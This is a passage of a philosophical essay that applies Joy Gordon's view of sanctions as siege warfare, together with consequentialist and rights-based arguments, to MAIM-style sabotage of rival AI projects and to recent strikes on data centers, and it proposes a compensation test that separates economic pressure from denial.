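### What a siege does

Gordon builds on Walzer, who calls siege the oldest form of total war. An army surrounds a city, stops food from getting in, and waits. The city can't hold out unless its soldiers eat, so civilians, whom military writers called "useless mouths", get what is left. More than a million civilians died of hunger and disease during the German siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, but Walzer notes that the soldiers there did not starve.

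Besiegers expect what Walzer calls "the fearful spectacle of the civilian dead" to make the leaders surrender before the last defender dies. He concludes that these civilian deaths are intentional, so double effect can't excuse them. A besieging army relies on such deaths to win, unlike an air force that bombs a munitions factory and gains nothing from the deaths next door.

Gordon adds that a siege reverses non-combatant immunity: the rule protects people who pose no threat, and a siege kills those people first. Infants, the old and the sick are the least able to withstand hunger and cold, and have the least say in whether the city surrenders. Their leaders make things worse by giving priority to the army and to themselves, some because they think defence is more urgent than hunger and others because they are corrupt.

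Commanders have long blamed the other side for the results of their sieges. When the Romans starved Jerusalem, their general Titus called God to witness that it was not his doing. In May 1998, according to a note in *Trade Controls for Political Ends*, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the deaths of Iraqi children were the fault of Saddam Hussein and not of the United States. Rulers who keep food for their friends do share the blame. But Walzer answers that Titus's excuse treats him as an impersonal agent of destruction, without any plans of his own. Titus chose to starve the city, and anyone who makes that choice can predict that ordinary people will be the last to eat.

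The law was slow to condemn this. After the Second World War, judges at Nuremberg acquitted Field Marshal von Leeb over an order to fire artillery at civilians escaping from Leningrad, because they found that custom allowed besiegers to drive civilians back. Walzer thought the law should instead require besiegers to let civilians leave. In 1977 the protocol to the Geneva Conventions that protects civilians from attack also prohibited starving them as a method of warfare. But treaties refer to "besieged" areas without defining them, as Chatham House (2019) notes in a briefing. Gordon therefore has to show that sanctions share the features that make sieges wrong, because she can't check them against a legal definition.

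### From the city wall to the world market

Gordon describes sanctions as "a bureaucratized, internationally organized form of siege warfare". Governments use laws and international pressure, instead of an army, to stop a country from trading. Some trade still gets through, as food sometimes got into besieged cities. Both sanctions and sieges target a largely civilian population and strangle its economy.

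One reply is that refusing to trade is only refusing to help. An article from the Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre at DePauw University, argues that someone who threatens to sabotage your children's grades unless you pay is using the children as a means, but someone who will tutor them only if you pay is doing nothing wrong. Killing someone violates a right, but it is much more doubtful that anyone has a right to do business with the West, so sanctions might be more like the tutor's refusal.

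A single government that stops buying another country's coffee is only declining to trade. That description fits UN sanctions much less well, because the Security Council can require every country to take part. If every tutor in town agreed to turn your children away until you quit your job, it would hardly matter that each of them was only declining to teach. In *Sanctions as Siege Warfare* (The Nation, March 1999), Gordon explains that the end of the Cold War made this kind of collective refusal possible on a global scale. Because sanctioned countries could no longer turn to the Soviet bloc for trade, sanctions could now break any country with a weak or import-dependent economy.

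A different defense is that the whole economy helps the government to fight. Soldiers use the roads, and farmers who feed civilians leave more food for the army. Gordon recognizes that this argument would make nearly everything a target, and she relies on Yoder's definition of innocence to resist it. Under that definition, people can be patriotic, support the war and work in the wartime economy and still be innocent, as long as they are no threat themselves. By the same reasoning, paying taxes that help fund a data center doesn't make a baker a legitimate target.

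Gordon also rejects the defense that a siege is the only way to win, arguing that if military necessity could justify deliberately harming civilians, the rule protecting them would forbid only pointless cruelty. Someone who thinks ethics has no place in war could accept that, but a government that imposes sanctions in the name of human rights or international law could not, because it is itself appealing to ethics and law.

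### Harm as a means

Gordon's argument from double effect starts with a bomb that misses a military base and destroys a schoolhouse half a mile away. The raid would have been just as successful if the schoolhouse had survived. But sanctions against an economy would count as a failure if the economy carried on as before. Commentators who complain that sanctions "didn't work" because they weren't tight enough mean that they didn't disrupt enough. The disruption is meant to produce protests, an uprising or a guilty conscience among the leaders. It is therefore a means to the sender's goal, and harms used as means cannot be justified by double effect.

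This shows that the sender intends to damage the economy, but it doesn't quite show that she intends anyone to die. An official might want factories to close and still be horrified when children fall ill. Her sanctions could work just as well if every child stayed healthy, because unemployed workers can protest without anybody dying. A general starving a city can't say the same, since a well-fed city has little reason to surrender. The comparison with siege is therefore exact only where sanctions rely on hunger and disease. Elsewhere, the sender intends to make people poorer, which Christiansen and Powers had already said could be permissible.

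Gordon answers that such an official should know better. The history of sieges shows that leaders will protect themselves and leave the weakest to bear the hardship. Sanctions also tend to strengthen the target government's hold on power, and they often fail. A government that imposes sanctions knowing this can't in good faith point to its good intentions. Foreseeing a harm is different from intending it, and Gordon herself writes that sanctions harm the vulnerable "intentionally, or at least predictably". But a government that foresees the harm and does nothing about it is still badly at fault.

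Walzer revised the doctrine of double effect to require that attackers avoid aiming at civilians and also try to reduce the harm to them, even at some disadvantage to themselves. He applied it to the British naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, which, according to studies he cites, led to about half a million civilian deaths from disease. British officials said they were targeting only the German army. Walzer answers that the army had first claim on food, so the blockade had to harm civilians before it could harm soldiers, and the strategy required the British to do nothing to spare them.

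The same reasoning applies to sanctions that work by denial, such as those meant to wreck an economy so that it can no longer support an army. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gordon's description of such sanctions as a "siege writ large". It concludes that they fail Walzer's test even if the sender does not want to hurt civilians, because they show no intention to minimize the harm.

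Governments can try to pass this test by exempting food and medicine. In the early years of sanctions, Iraq could in principle import both, but it could not buy much of the equipment for growing food, purifying water or generating electricity, because that equipment might also help its army or industry. *Chokehold on the World*, Gordon's review in The Nation of several books on sanctions, quotes an aid worker who summed up the policy as "We break their legs, and then we give them crutches."

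Gordon doubts that better exemptions would solve the problem. In a note to her longer article, *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), she observes that exemptions generous enough to prevent mass unemployment would turn the sanctions into a partial embargo. Defenders of milder sanctions could accept this, since a partial embargo may be all they want. It is a problem mainly for people who hope to cripple a whole economy without harming anyone's health.

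### Does a peaceful purpose help?

Christiansen and Powers think that sanctions differ from sieges because their purpose is to avoid war. Gordon agrees that the purposes may differ, but she thinks a peaceful purpose makes the harm harder to excuse. She argues that people fighting for survival are sometimes allowed to kill even innocent people, but a government enforcing international law has no such excuse because its own survival is not at stake. She writes that it is hard to make sense of killing civilians as "collateral damage" in the name of human rights. Sanctions therefore violate non-combatant immunity if they are like sieges, and inflict similar suffering with less reason if they are not.

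This is a good answer to a government that wants to punish another country or make a point. It is less convincing when sanctions might stop a genocide, because innocent people's survival is at stake even if the survival of the country imposing them is not. Gordon apparently makes an exception for such cases, since Pattison reports that one of her objections, seemingly the one about using innocent people, does not apply when the aim is to prevent the deaths of other innocent people.

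Pattison thinks the exception removes almost all of the objection's force. If no innocent lives are at stake, he says, harming innocent people would usually be disproportionate anyway, so the objection rules out little else. That seems right about sanctions that kill. But a small economic loss might be proportionate to a modest political gain, and the people who suffered it could still complain that a foreign government had used them to get its way.

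Proponents of MAIM would claim this exception, since they say that a rival's project could threaten everyone's survival and call sabotage self-defence. If they are right about a particular project, they would have the excuse that Gordon denies to peaceful sanctions, but they would also be in the position of an army at war, which may not starve civilians. A right to disable the data center wouldn't include a right to make the engineers' children go hungry until their parents stopped work.

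### Rich countries, and losses that leave everyone fed

Gordon thinks that seizing $1,000 from a poor family can be a form of violence. If the loss leaves the family with a house heated to only 40 degrees Fahrenheit in winter, someone may fall ill, or an existing illness may become fatal. The same seizure would merely annoy a comfortable household, so the moral objection depends on how much the victim has left.

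A rich country can often absorb a loss. When the United States stopped selling grain to the Soviet Union in 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviets paid more and bought it from Canada and Argentina. *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* gives this example in its notes, along with the Arab oil boycott, which inconvenienced Americans but did not devastate them. If a cyberattack ruined a training run in the United States or China, shops there would still have food.

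A country's past wealth does not guarantee that its people will be protected, though. Gordon writes in The Nation that obesity was the most common health problem among Iraqi children in the 1980s. After a decade of sanctions, on top of massive bombing, the middle class had lost everything. Rich countries also have poor households, and middle-income countries have more of them. A government might protect these households from an economic loss, or it might cut clinics and pensions to pay for a new data center. Such cuts would repeat the siege pattern, with the government shifting hardship onto the poor through its budget instead of through food rations.

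Gordon also limits her argument to sanctions that affect an economy as a whole. She says that measures affecting only political and military leaders, such as seizing their foreign bank accounts, don't raise the same ethical issues. Many real measures fall between the two. Pattison cites an estimate that sanctions after the Lockerbie bombing cost Libya $18 billion in lost revenue, although they were far from a total embargo. Sabotaging a frontier AI project would also fall in between, because it would be a much narrower attack than closing a country's ports, but the losses could spread well beyond the leaders who ordered the project.

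When coercion only slows a rival's growth, the siege argument loses its strongest premises. Gordon compares sanctions to siege warfare to the extent that they deprive vulnerable people of the food, clean water, medical care and fuel they need to survive. Slowing a country's income growth from 5 percent to 2 percent does not deprive them of these things, at least if the government keeps providing for the poor. The weakest also do not necessarily suffer first, since investors and engineers would probably feel the loss of an AI project before infants or the elderly did.

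The premises would apply again if the sabotage spread. According to The Nation, Iraq couldn't freely import computers, telecommunications equipment, parts for the electrical grid or chlorine for drinking water. A state determined to stop its rival from rebuilding an AI project would have reasons to attack some of the same things, particularly the power supply. Cutting off electricity to hospitals and water-treatment plants would endanger the sick and the very young in a rich country too.

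Gordon's *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* argues that sanctions violate Immanuel Kant's principle that human beings are ends in themselves, because they use the suffering of innocent people as a means of persuasion. This objection could apply even if nobody became ill. Suppose a government slows a rival's growth in the hope that disappointed citizens will turn against their leaders. A young couple who would have bought a home at thirty now have to wait until forty. They have enough to eat, and their complaint is far weaker than that of a family in besieged Leningrad, but a foreign government has still set back their lives to put pressure on somebody else. They couldn't make that complaint if the government had only wanted to stop a dangerous project and their delay had been a side effect that didn't help it do so.

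## The view that only expected harm matters

A consequentialist judges actions by their results alone. If a foreign government's actions make a couple wait ten more years, until they are forty, to buy a home, she considers this equally bad whether the government wanted to disappoint them or only wanted to stop a dangerous project, provided nothing else differs. She judges any threat by how much harm it is likely to do, how much it is likely to prevent, and whether another policy would do better.

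Someone who holds this view estimates a threat's expected harm by multiplying the probability that a government will carry it out by the harm this would do. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 100 expected deaths. She adds any harm the threat itself causes, such as fear, and compares the total with the harm the threat prevents. Then she does the same for the alternatives, including doing nothing.

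This view seems to favour economic threats strongly, because losing income is usually much less bad than dying in a nuclear war. But governments find milder threats easier to carry out and to keep up. No nuclear power has ever carried out a nuclear threat against another, whereas governments regularly impose sanctions and often leave them in place for years, as with the UN sanctions on Iraq from 1990 to 2003.

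### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government could deter its rival with either a nuclear threat or an economic one. All the numbers here are invented.

| Threat | Chance of carrying it out each year | Deaths if carried out | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Economic | 10% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Economic, with a much higher toll | 10% | 1 million | 100,000 |

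The government is a hundred times more likely to carry out the economic threat than the nuclear one, but the economic threat's expected deaths are still only a twentieth as high. The expected deaths would be equal if the economic measure killed one million people. A measure that kills 50,000 people each year it is in force would reach that total after twenty years.

The table leaves out the harm from whatever the threats are meant to prevent. Suppose they are meant to prevent an invasion of a neighbouring country, and the government carries out its threat if and only if the rival invades. The yearly chance of an invasion is then 0.1 percent under the nuclear threat and 10 percent under the economic one, which is a much weaker deterrent. If an invasion kills 100,000 people, the additional invasions kill an expected 9,900 people a year, and the economic threat still leads to far less expected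 harm. If an invasion kills more than about 960,000, the nuclear threat leads to less.

Nobody knows the real probabilities. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and in the 77 years since then no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. If the yearly chance of such a war were 0.1 percent, 77 years without one would be about 93 percent likely. If it were 1 percent, they would still be 46 percent likely, so we can't tell from the historical record which figure is closer. But the higher figure would raise the expected deaths in the example from 100,000 a year to a million.

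The comparison also assumes that a government makes only one of the two threats. If it makes both, as it presumably would under MAIM, the 5,000 expected deaths from sabotage are added to the 100,000 from nuclear war. The sabotage's effect on the risk of nuclear war could then matter more than its effect on the economy. If it lowered the yearly chance of war from 0.1 to 0.095 percent, it would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. If it raised the chance to 0.2 percent, it would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, twenty times the original 5,000.

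### How often sanctions work

If a government imposes sanctions and its target doesn't give way, people suffer from the sanctions as well as from whatever they were supposed to stop. A consequentialist therefore cares a great deal about how often sanctions succeed.

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which studied 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 and found success in about a third of them. An earlier edition scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 9 or more counted as a success, so a somewhat successful result to which sanctions made a modest contribution was enough.

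Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes that the earlier edition had found among 115 cases, and accepted five. He attributed 18 of the others to force. For example, India conquered Hyderabad in four days, and Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956 after the Soviet Union threatened them with nuclear attack. He found no real concessions in another eight, classed six as trade disputes, and judged three impossible to decide. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of less than 5 percent, and three of the five were over trivial issues, such as Canada's decision not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

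Pape asks whether sanctions can achieve political goals on their own, so he gives them no credit for helping an army to win. A consequentialist would want to count that help, since a war that ends sooner may kill fewer people. But even if Hufbauer and colleagues are right, sanctions fail about two-thirds of the time.

Greater economic losses don't seem to help much either. Pape found no statistically significant relationship between how much a country lost and whether it gave in. Iraq had lost 48 percent of its national product for over five years without yielding. Only eight cases had losses of at least 4.6 percent, so his test could easily have missed a real effect. Still, a government that expects sanctions to fail has little reason to think that doubling the hardship will make them work.

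In a larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. *Sanctions Effectiveness*, an online chapter, reproduces Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi's 2014 analysis of 1,412 cases. The success rate is 27 percent if only full or partial surrender by the target counts, and 41 percent if negotiated settlements also count. Leaving out the cases with no recorded final outcome then raises it to 56 percent.

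### Threats that succeed before sanctions begin

A list of the sanctions that governments have imposed leaves out the threats that worked without them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government threatens 100 others. Sixty give in at once. The government imposes sanctions on the other 40, and ten of those give in later. Someone who studies only the 40 will report a success rate of 25 percent, although the government got its way 70 times out of 100. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the 40 were the most stubborn or the least convinced that the threat was real.

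Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, looked for this effect in 195 cases in which the United States threatened other countries over trade, labour standards or the environment. He chose these cases because American law often requires a public procedure before sanctions begin, so even threats leave a record. In 69 percent of the cases, the United States never imposed the sanctions. It won significant concessions in 66.7 percent of those, compared with 41.7 percent of the cases where it imposed sanctions.

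Two of the five successes that Pape accepts fit this pattern. South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and El Salvador agreed not to release three prisoners. Drezner lists both among the very few cases in the Hufbauer data that ended at the threat stage.

This is encouraging for anyone who prefers economic threats, because a threat that works at once does little harm. But a dispute over fishing nets is a poor guide to one over national survival. Drezner accepts that high stakes might lower the overall success rate, but argues that the successes would still come mostly at the threat stage. His examples from security policy include Yugoslavia's arrest of Slobodan Milosevic in 2001, after the United States threatened to withdraw aid. He doesn't have comparable statistics for high-stakes disputes, partly because governments on both sides like to keep them secret.

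His explanation of why threats fail is less encouraging for AI deterrence. Two countries that expect to quarrel again worry that a concession now will weaken them next time. This makes the target more likely to refuse and the sender more likely to carry out its threat, which usually leads to a long deadlock. The United States and China clearly expect further quarrels, and giving up a leading AI project would be an unusually large concession. A rival might also not believe the threat. If so, the sender would end up carrying out the sabotage in the cases where it was least likely to change the rival's mind, though it might still destroy the project.

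### Gordon's utilitarian case against comprehensive sanctions

Besides her siege argument, Gordon makes a utilitarian argument against comprehensive sanctions. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, add up everyone's benefits and harms and give each person equal weight. In *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* she argues that comprehensive sanctions are almost certain to do considerable human damage, since they can't have any economic effect without it, and that they are unlikely to achieve their political aims. She therefore doubts that any particular case would pass a utilitarian test.

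Her test, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has two parts. Sanctions must do less harm than the aggression or abuses they are meant to prevent, both overall and to the population under sanctions. A strict utilitarian would drop the second part, and would approve of sanctions that killed 1,000 of an invader's citizens and saved 20,000 of its neighbour's, even though the invader's own people were worse off.

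Iraq is Gordon's main example. She writes that estimates of Kuwaiti casualties from the 1990 invasion, soldiers included, go no higher than 20,000, far below the disputed figure of 237,000 for young children killed by the sanctions. Her comparison leaves out harm the sanctions may have prevented later, such as an Iraqi attack on another neighbour or a similar invasion by some other government. Any such benefits should count too, but someone who relies on them needs evidence that they were likely.

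Utilitarians also have to compare the alternatives, and the peaceful option isn't always the best one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a targeted military strike might do much less harm than comprehensive sanctions, and that an intervention might end a massacre years sooner. The same comparison can justify narrow sanctions. Banning ten generals from travelling may have only a 5 percent chance of stopping a massacre, but it would do almost no harm.

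One reply to Gordon is that she has the wrong idea of success, because governments often announce one goal and pursue another. An essay in Cato Unbound from the Hufbauer side of the debate gives the example of President Reagan's symbolic sanctions on the Soviet Union in 1983, after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner. Informed officials hardly expected Soviet policy to change, though the sanctions may well have satisfied an angry public. The political scientist David Baldwin argues that sanctions can also send a message about what a government will tolerate, and that the message is stronger when phrased as a demand. On this view, a government may achieve what it wanted even if the target never obeys. Nossal (1989) objects that Baldwin is still looking for a rational purpose behind every case, and thinks that some governments simply want to hurt a country that has displeased them.

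Pape complains that Baldwin's standard makes failure impossible, because Baldwin counts just harming the target as a partial success. For a consequentialist, whether something is called a success matters less than how much good it does. Satisfying the public at home is a small benefit compared with deaths abroad, and revenge is no benefit unless it deters someone. Sending a message could be worth more, but a government can do that without impoverishing anyone. It can give up valuable exports of its own, which shows that it is serious because it bears part of the cost.

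Drezner's evidence suggests a better reply. Threats work only if other governments believe them, and they may stop believing a government that never carries one out. Sanctions that fail against one country might therefore help later threats succeed against others, and Gordon's calculation would leave out this benefit. But the benefit is very hard to measure, and a government could use it to excuse almost any failure. It would also be a strange justification to give a sick child's parents, because it means their country is being sanctioned to influence other governments.

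### Why rights-based writers reject the calculation

Suppose Ramsey's plan of tying babies to car bumpers would prevent 40,000 road deaths a year. If the lives saved outweighed the distress to the babies and their parents, a consequentialist would have to support the plan. She would also have to support Walzer's police force, which threatens to kill murderers' families, if the threat worked well enough and the police rarely had to carry it out.

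Rights-based writers think this is the wrong way to reason about people. A baby has a right not to be tied to a car bumper, even if the benefits to everybody else outweigh the harm to the baby. Similarly, these writers would not accept that a government may starve a rival's citizens just because the alternative has a higher expected death toll. In their view, the citizens are not liable to be starved, even if a nuclear threat would be worse.

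Many of these writers still think numbers matter when they are large enough. McMahan, quoted in a note in Pattison, holds that a harm can be justified as the lesser evil only if it is substantially less than the harm it prevents. Killing innocent people can be justified only if the alternative is "very significantly worse". A measure that killed 50,000 people and saved 60,000 would satisfy a consequentialist but not McMahan. The philosopher David Rodin is stricter and thinks intended harms to innocent people are almost never permissible.

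Pattison gives consequences a lot of weight, but he also cares about who bears them. Innocent people will suffer some harm in any case, and he thinks sanctions are sometimes better than either war or doing nothing, partly because they are likely to spread that harm more fairly. A pure expected-harm calculation leaves out this kind of fairness, so it would treat 50,000 deaths among the poorest people in one country as no worse than 50,000 deaths spread evenly across several.

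The disagreement is sharpest when the stakes are enormous and the probabilities are guesses, as they are with superintelligence. Suppose an official believes that wrecking a rival's economy has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected lives saved, so she could justify wrecking the economy even if doing so killed half a million people. If the true chance is one in a million, she saves only 8,000 expected lives and still kills half a million people. A careful consequentialist might adopt a firm rule against acting on such guesses because they so easily go wrong, particularly when the official's own country would gain from the rival's ruin. A rights-based writer would object even if the official had the probability right.

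## Is the rival's lost prosperity the aim of the threat or a side effect?

Someone who refuses to wreck a country's economy based on a guess might still be willing to sabotage one dangerous project there, even if the sabotage also cost ordinary people money. It matters whether the saboteur's plan depends on making those people poorer.

A man whose neighbour plans to burn down his house could threaten to wipe out the savings of the neighbour's daughter. He could also go into the neighbour's garage and pour away the petrol. Suppose the daughter paid for the petrol, thinking it was for the lawnmower. She loses money either way, but pouring away the petrol would still protect the house if somebody paid her back. The threat to her savings wouldn't, because it works only if her father is afraid she will lose them.

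Economic pressure is like the threat to her savings, and denial is like pouring away the petrol. One of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of denial is the freezing of Libya's state funds during the Arab Spring, meant to stop Muammar Gaddafi from paying mercenaries. The freeze may well have hurt ordinary Libyans, but it would have stopped him from paying them even if it hadn't. A threat holds people's prosperity hostage when it relies on their loss to work. If it works some other way, they may still lose a great deal and have a serious complaint, but they are more like the people who live next to the munitions factory than hostages.

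### The compensation test

One way to tell pressure from denial is to ask whether the threat would still work if someone fully compensated every citizen for the loss. If a government bans a rival's wine, hoping that the growers will complain to their rulers, the ban would fail because compensated growers would have nothing to complain about. But blocking the special steel a rival needs for missiles would still work, because the missile factory's workers can't build missiles without it, even if they are compensated.

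The foundation must pay the citizens, and their government must not be able to tax that money to replace what it lost. Under those conditions, pressure on a whole population fails the test and denial passes.

Some kinds of pressure also pass the test. Freezing ten generals' bank accounts might change their minds even if the public is prospering. Baldwin argues that sanctions that barely harm an economy can still move a government that fears embarrassment or being seen as a pariah. The foundation can do nothing about embarrassment. These threats are coercive, but they don't work by putting the public's prosperity at risk.

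Other threats look like denial but fail the test. Suppose American officials sabotaged China's data centers to keep the United States richer than China. They wouldn't need anyone in China to protest or any Chinese leader to give in. But they would need people in China to be poorer, and the foundation's payments would make those people as rich as they would have been anyway, so the officials would have achieved nothing.

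A threat can pass the test and still be impermissible. A saboteur who blew up a dam to flood a data center wouldn't need to harm anyone downstream, but he might still drown a town, and no foundation could compensate the people who died.

### What the MAIM paper relies on

Most of MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, is denial. Insiders tamper with the training data or with the model's weights (the numbers that a training run produces), or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished AI is mediocre. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Such sabotage can't put pressure on anyone while it stays secret, because officials who blame bad luck for their disappointing AI don't know that anyone wants something from them.

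The paper's example escalation ladder also includes stealing model weights. The thief takes a copy, so the victim keeps its AI and most of the growth it brings, and mainly loses its lead. If all sabotage were like this, the foundation would have little to pay for.

A table near the end of the paper matches each danger from AI with a response. Competitiveness, chiefly making AI chips at home, is the response to the shifting basis of economic power, while MAIM is the response to superweapons and to losing control of automated AI research. By this scheme, a state that feared only its rival's wealth should build chip factories rather than resort to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that merely run consumer services.

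The paper isn't entirely consistent about this. It predicts that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and it expects countries with more AI chips to outcompete the others economically. A government that believed both claims might sabotage a rival just for pulling ahead, and compensating the rival would then defeat part of the purpose of the sabotage.

The ladder openly includes pressure at its top, where states may resort to "threatening non-AI assets". The paper also suggests that if a rival buries its data centers to protect them from missiles, other states could threaten non-AI assets to deter the project long before it goes online. It doesn't say which assets, but suppose they include a commercial port. Destroying the port wouldn't stop an underground training run, so the threat would work only if the rival's government cared more about the port than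 about the AI. If the foundation compensated everyone who depended on the port, the threat would lose much of its force. A threat to sink a warship might keep its force despite such compensation, since few people's incomes depend on the warship.

### The defense of September 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja lean further towards denial. The original paper's conclusion warned that a state seeking a monopoly on power could expect a "retaliatory response". In their defense of MAIM, published six months after the paper first appeared, they insist that it doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the victim's knowing who was responsible. Denial can work anonymously, because a sabotaged computer stops working whoever sabotaged it, but pressure is much harder to apply that way, since the target has to know whom to satisfy.

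Rehman and his co-authors object that a state loses essentially as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it is unclear why the threat would make any state give up. This may make the threat less effective, but it also makes it easier to defend morally. A kidnapper can pressure a father because the father gets his daughter back only if he obeys. If a government loses the same project whether it obeys or not, it has nothing extra to lose by refusing.

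Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that went ahead anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. This cost passes the compensation test, because paying the citizens wouldn't put the money back into the research budget. But they also recommend "escalating interventions" to communicate discomfort, and say that reluctant states may be "pressured through deterrence" into cooperating. If the rival hardened its project regardless, they say, other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps", which they don't specify. Further attacks on the project would still be mostly denial, but attacks on the wider economy would hold people's prosperity hostage.

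Even a threat aimed only at the project might frighten a government mainly because the government wants the growth the project would bring. Compensating its citizens for losing that growth would make the government less afraid, and it might go ahead. The threatening state could still stop the project by carrying out the sabotage, whereas nuclear retaliation gains nothing once the threat has failed.

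### Would it be enough to threaten AI projects?

Several critics doubt that sabotage can stop a project. Their doubt matters morally because a state whose narrow threat fails will be tempted to make a broader one.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives its author's own views, argues that sabotage would probably only cause delay. Developers who discover an attack can return to the last good saved version of their model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises, which the author admits are a limited sample, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, and both sides kept making progress, though more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can rebuild its data centers or move training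 elsewhere.

A delay alone might not deter a government that expects AI to bring it global dominance. The MIRI essay concludes that the threat would probably have to include attacks on non-AI assets, or even general hostilities. It also finds MAIM circular, because a state needs inspections to know when a rival has gone too far, but is supposed to get those inspections by threatening sabotage if the rival goes too far. A state could avoid this by threatening assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which the essay compares to blackmail.

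Denial can also do wider damage without turning into pressure. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists actions that China might take against an American project, from cyberattacks to assassinating researchers, firing missiles at data centers and the electricity grid, and setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. The explosion would wreck electronics across the continental United States and might set AI back by years. It would pass the compensation test, because it would stop the AI whether or not anybody else's electronics survived, but it would be far worse for civilians than most economic pressure. Delaney thinks the extreme options are much less likely than the mild ones, and he puts the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He mentions in a note that states might also apply pressure unrelated to AI, such as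 sanctions.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that states unable to do enough damage through sabotage may see few ways to survive without escalating.

These critics have good reasons to expect delay, but delay might be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. A series of six-month delays could provide some of that time even if none of them ended the project. If the delays weren't enough, that still wouldn't justify threatening the rival's ports. Similarly, a reason to pour away the father's petrol isn't a reason to take his daughter's savings, even if he can buy more petrol.

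The MIRI essay suggests another way to keep the threat limited to denial, by intervening earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or concentrates them in large data centers. Both activities are easier to monitor than automated research. But the essay accepts that intervening earlier would delay some of AI's other benefits. The side effects on growth could be much larger, even though the threat would still be denial.

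### What else runs in the data centers

The denial argument is easiest to accept when a data center only trains a dangerous AI, but recent attacks have hit data centers that do much more.

In October 2026 Ukraine struck three of the six data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian company that runs taxi, map, delivery and payment services. According to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), two of them stopped operating, and other companies' websites, including some news outlets, also had problems. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Meduza's *Alice is still chugging along, though she's showing clear signs* (2026), a collection of readers' letters, reports that the strikes affected millions of people in Russia and other countries, many of whom couldn't access their cloud files or their money in Yandex Pay.

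The first strike came on October 8, and Yandex Pay was partly working again by October 13. Rides and deliveries were available by October 19, but the cloud service for businesses was still restricted, with no date for full restoration, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says Ride and Delivery Services Are Available Again* (2026). Yandex had reported 64,000 cloud customers earlier in the year. Repairs will reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*.

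Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

An accident at a data center can also cause this sort of trouble. One April weekend, a fault during routine maintenance cut the power for 14 minutes at a facility run by the Ukrainian cloud company De Novo, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Most online services restored in Ukraine after data center outage*. The fault also cut off access to the backup batteries and generators. According to The Record's *Ukrainian state and banking services restored after data center outage*, the failure took down the government's Diia app, local banks, a postal company and contactless payments, and recovery took nearly six hours. Some people in Kyiv couldn't use their phones to pay for the metro.

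Most of these losses are temporary, and the foundation could compensate people for them fairly easily. Others are harder to repair. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reports permanent damage. If a hospital kept its only copy of patients' records in such a data center, a cyberattack could endanger people who had never heard of the AI project.

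The Iranian strikes on Amazon's facilities in March 2026 also show how hard it can be to tell denial from pressure. Kahn quotes an Iranian news agency's claim that Iran hit the Bahrain site to identify its role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, which sounds closer to denial. But Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, thinks it is unclear whether Iran meant to hit that site. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) read Iran's targeting of civilian infrastructure as a message that conflict with Iran would be expensive, which is pressure. If the foundation had compensated every bank customer and business in the Gulf, the strikes could still have disrupted military computing but would have sent a much weaker message.

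It is sometimes correct to call a data center a military target. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on the public cloud, and Amazon hosts an American military AI system called Maven. The same company may be helping an army choose targets while also helping civilians pay for groceries.

### Denial and proportionality

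Denial still has to be proportionate. The just-war rule, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, counts all the harms but only some of the benefits. Harm to people in neutral countries counts, so harm to Yandex's users abroad would too. An incidental economic boost doesn't count as a benefit, so an American government that sabotaged a Chinese project couldn't include the extra profits of American AI companies.

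If sabotage only delays a project, the calculation also has to cover the whole series of attacks. Suppose each attack sets the project back six months and interrupts payments for five days. Delaying it for three years would take about six attacks and leave people without payments for about a month in total. That might be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe, but it is much worse than the five days an official might mention when proposing the first attack.

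With her siege objection, Gordon can fault the sender of economic pressure for using civilians' hardship as a means. The objection applies differently to denial, where the better complaint is that civilians suffer before the real target is harmed, as in the British blockade of Germany. A narrow attack on a computer cluster avoids this problem because it damages the cluster first.

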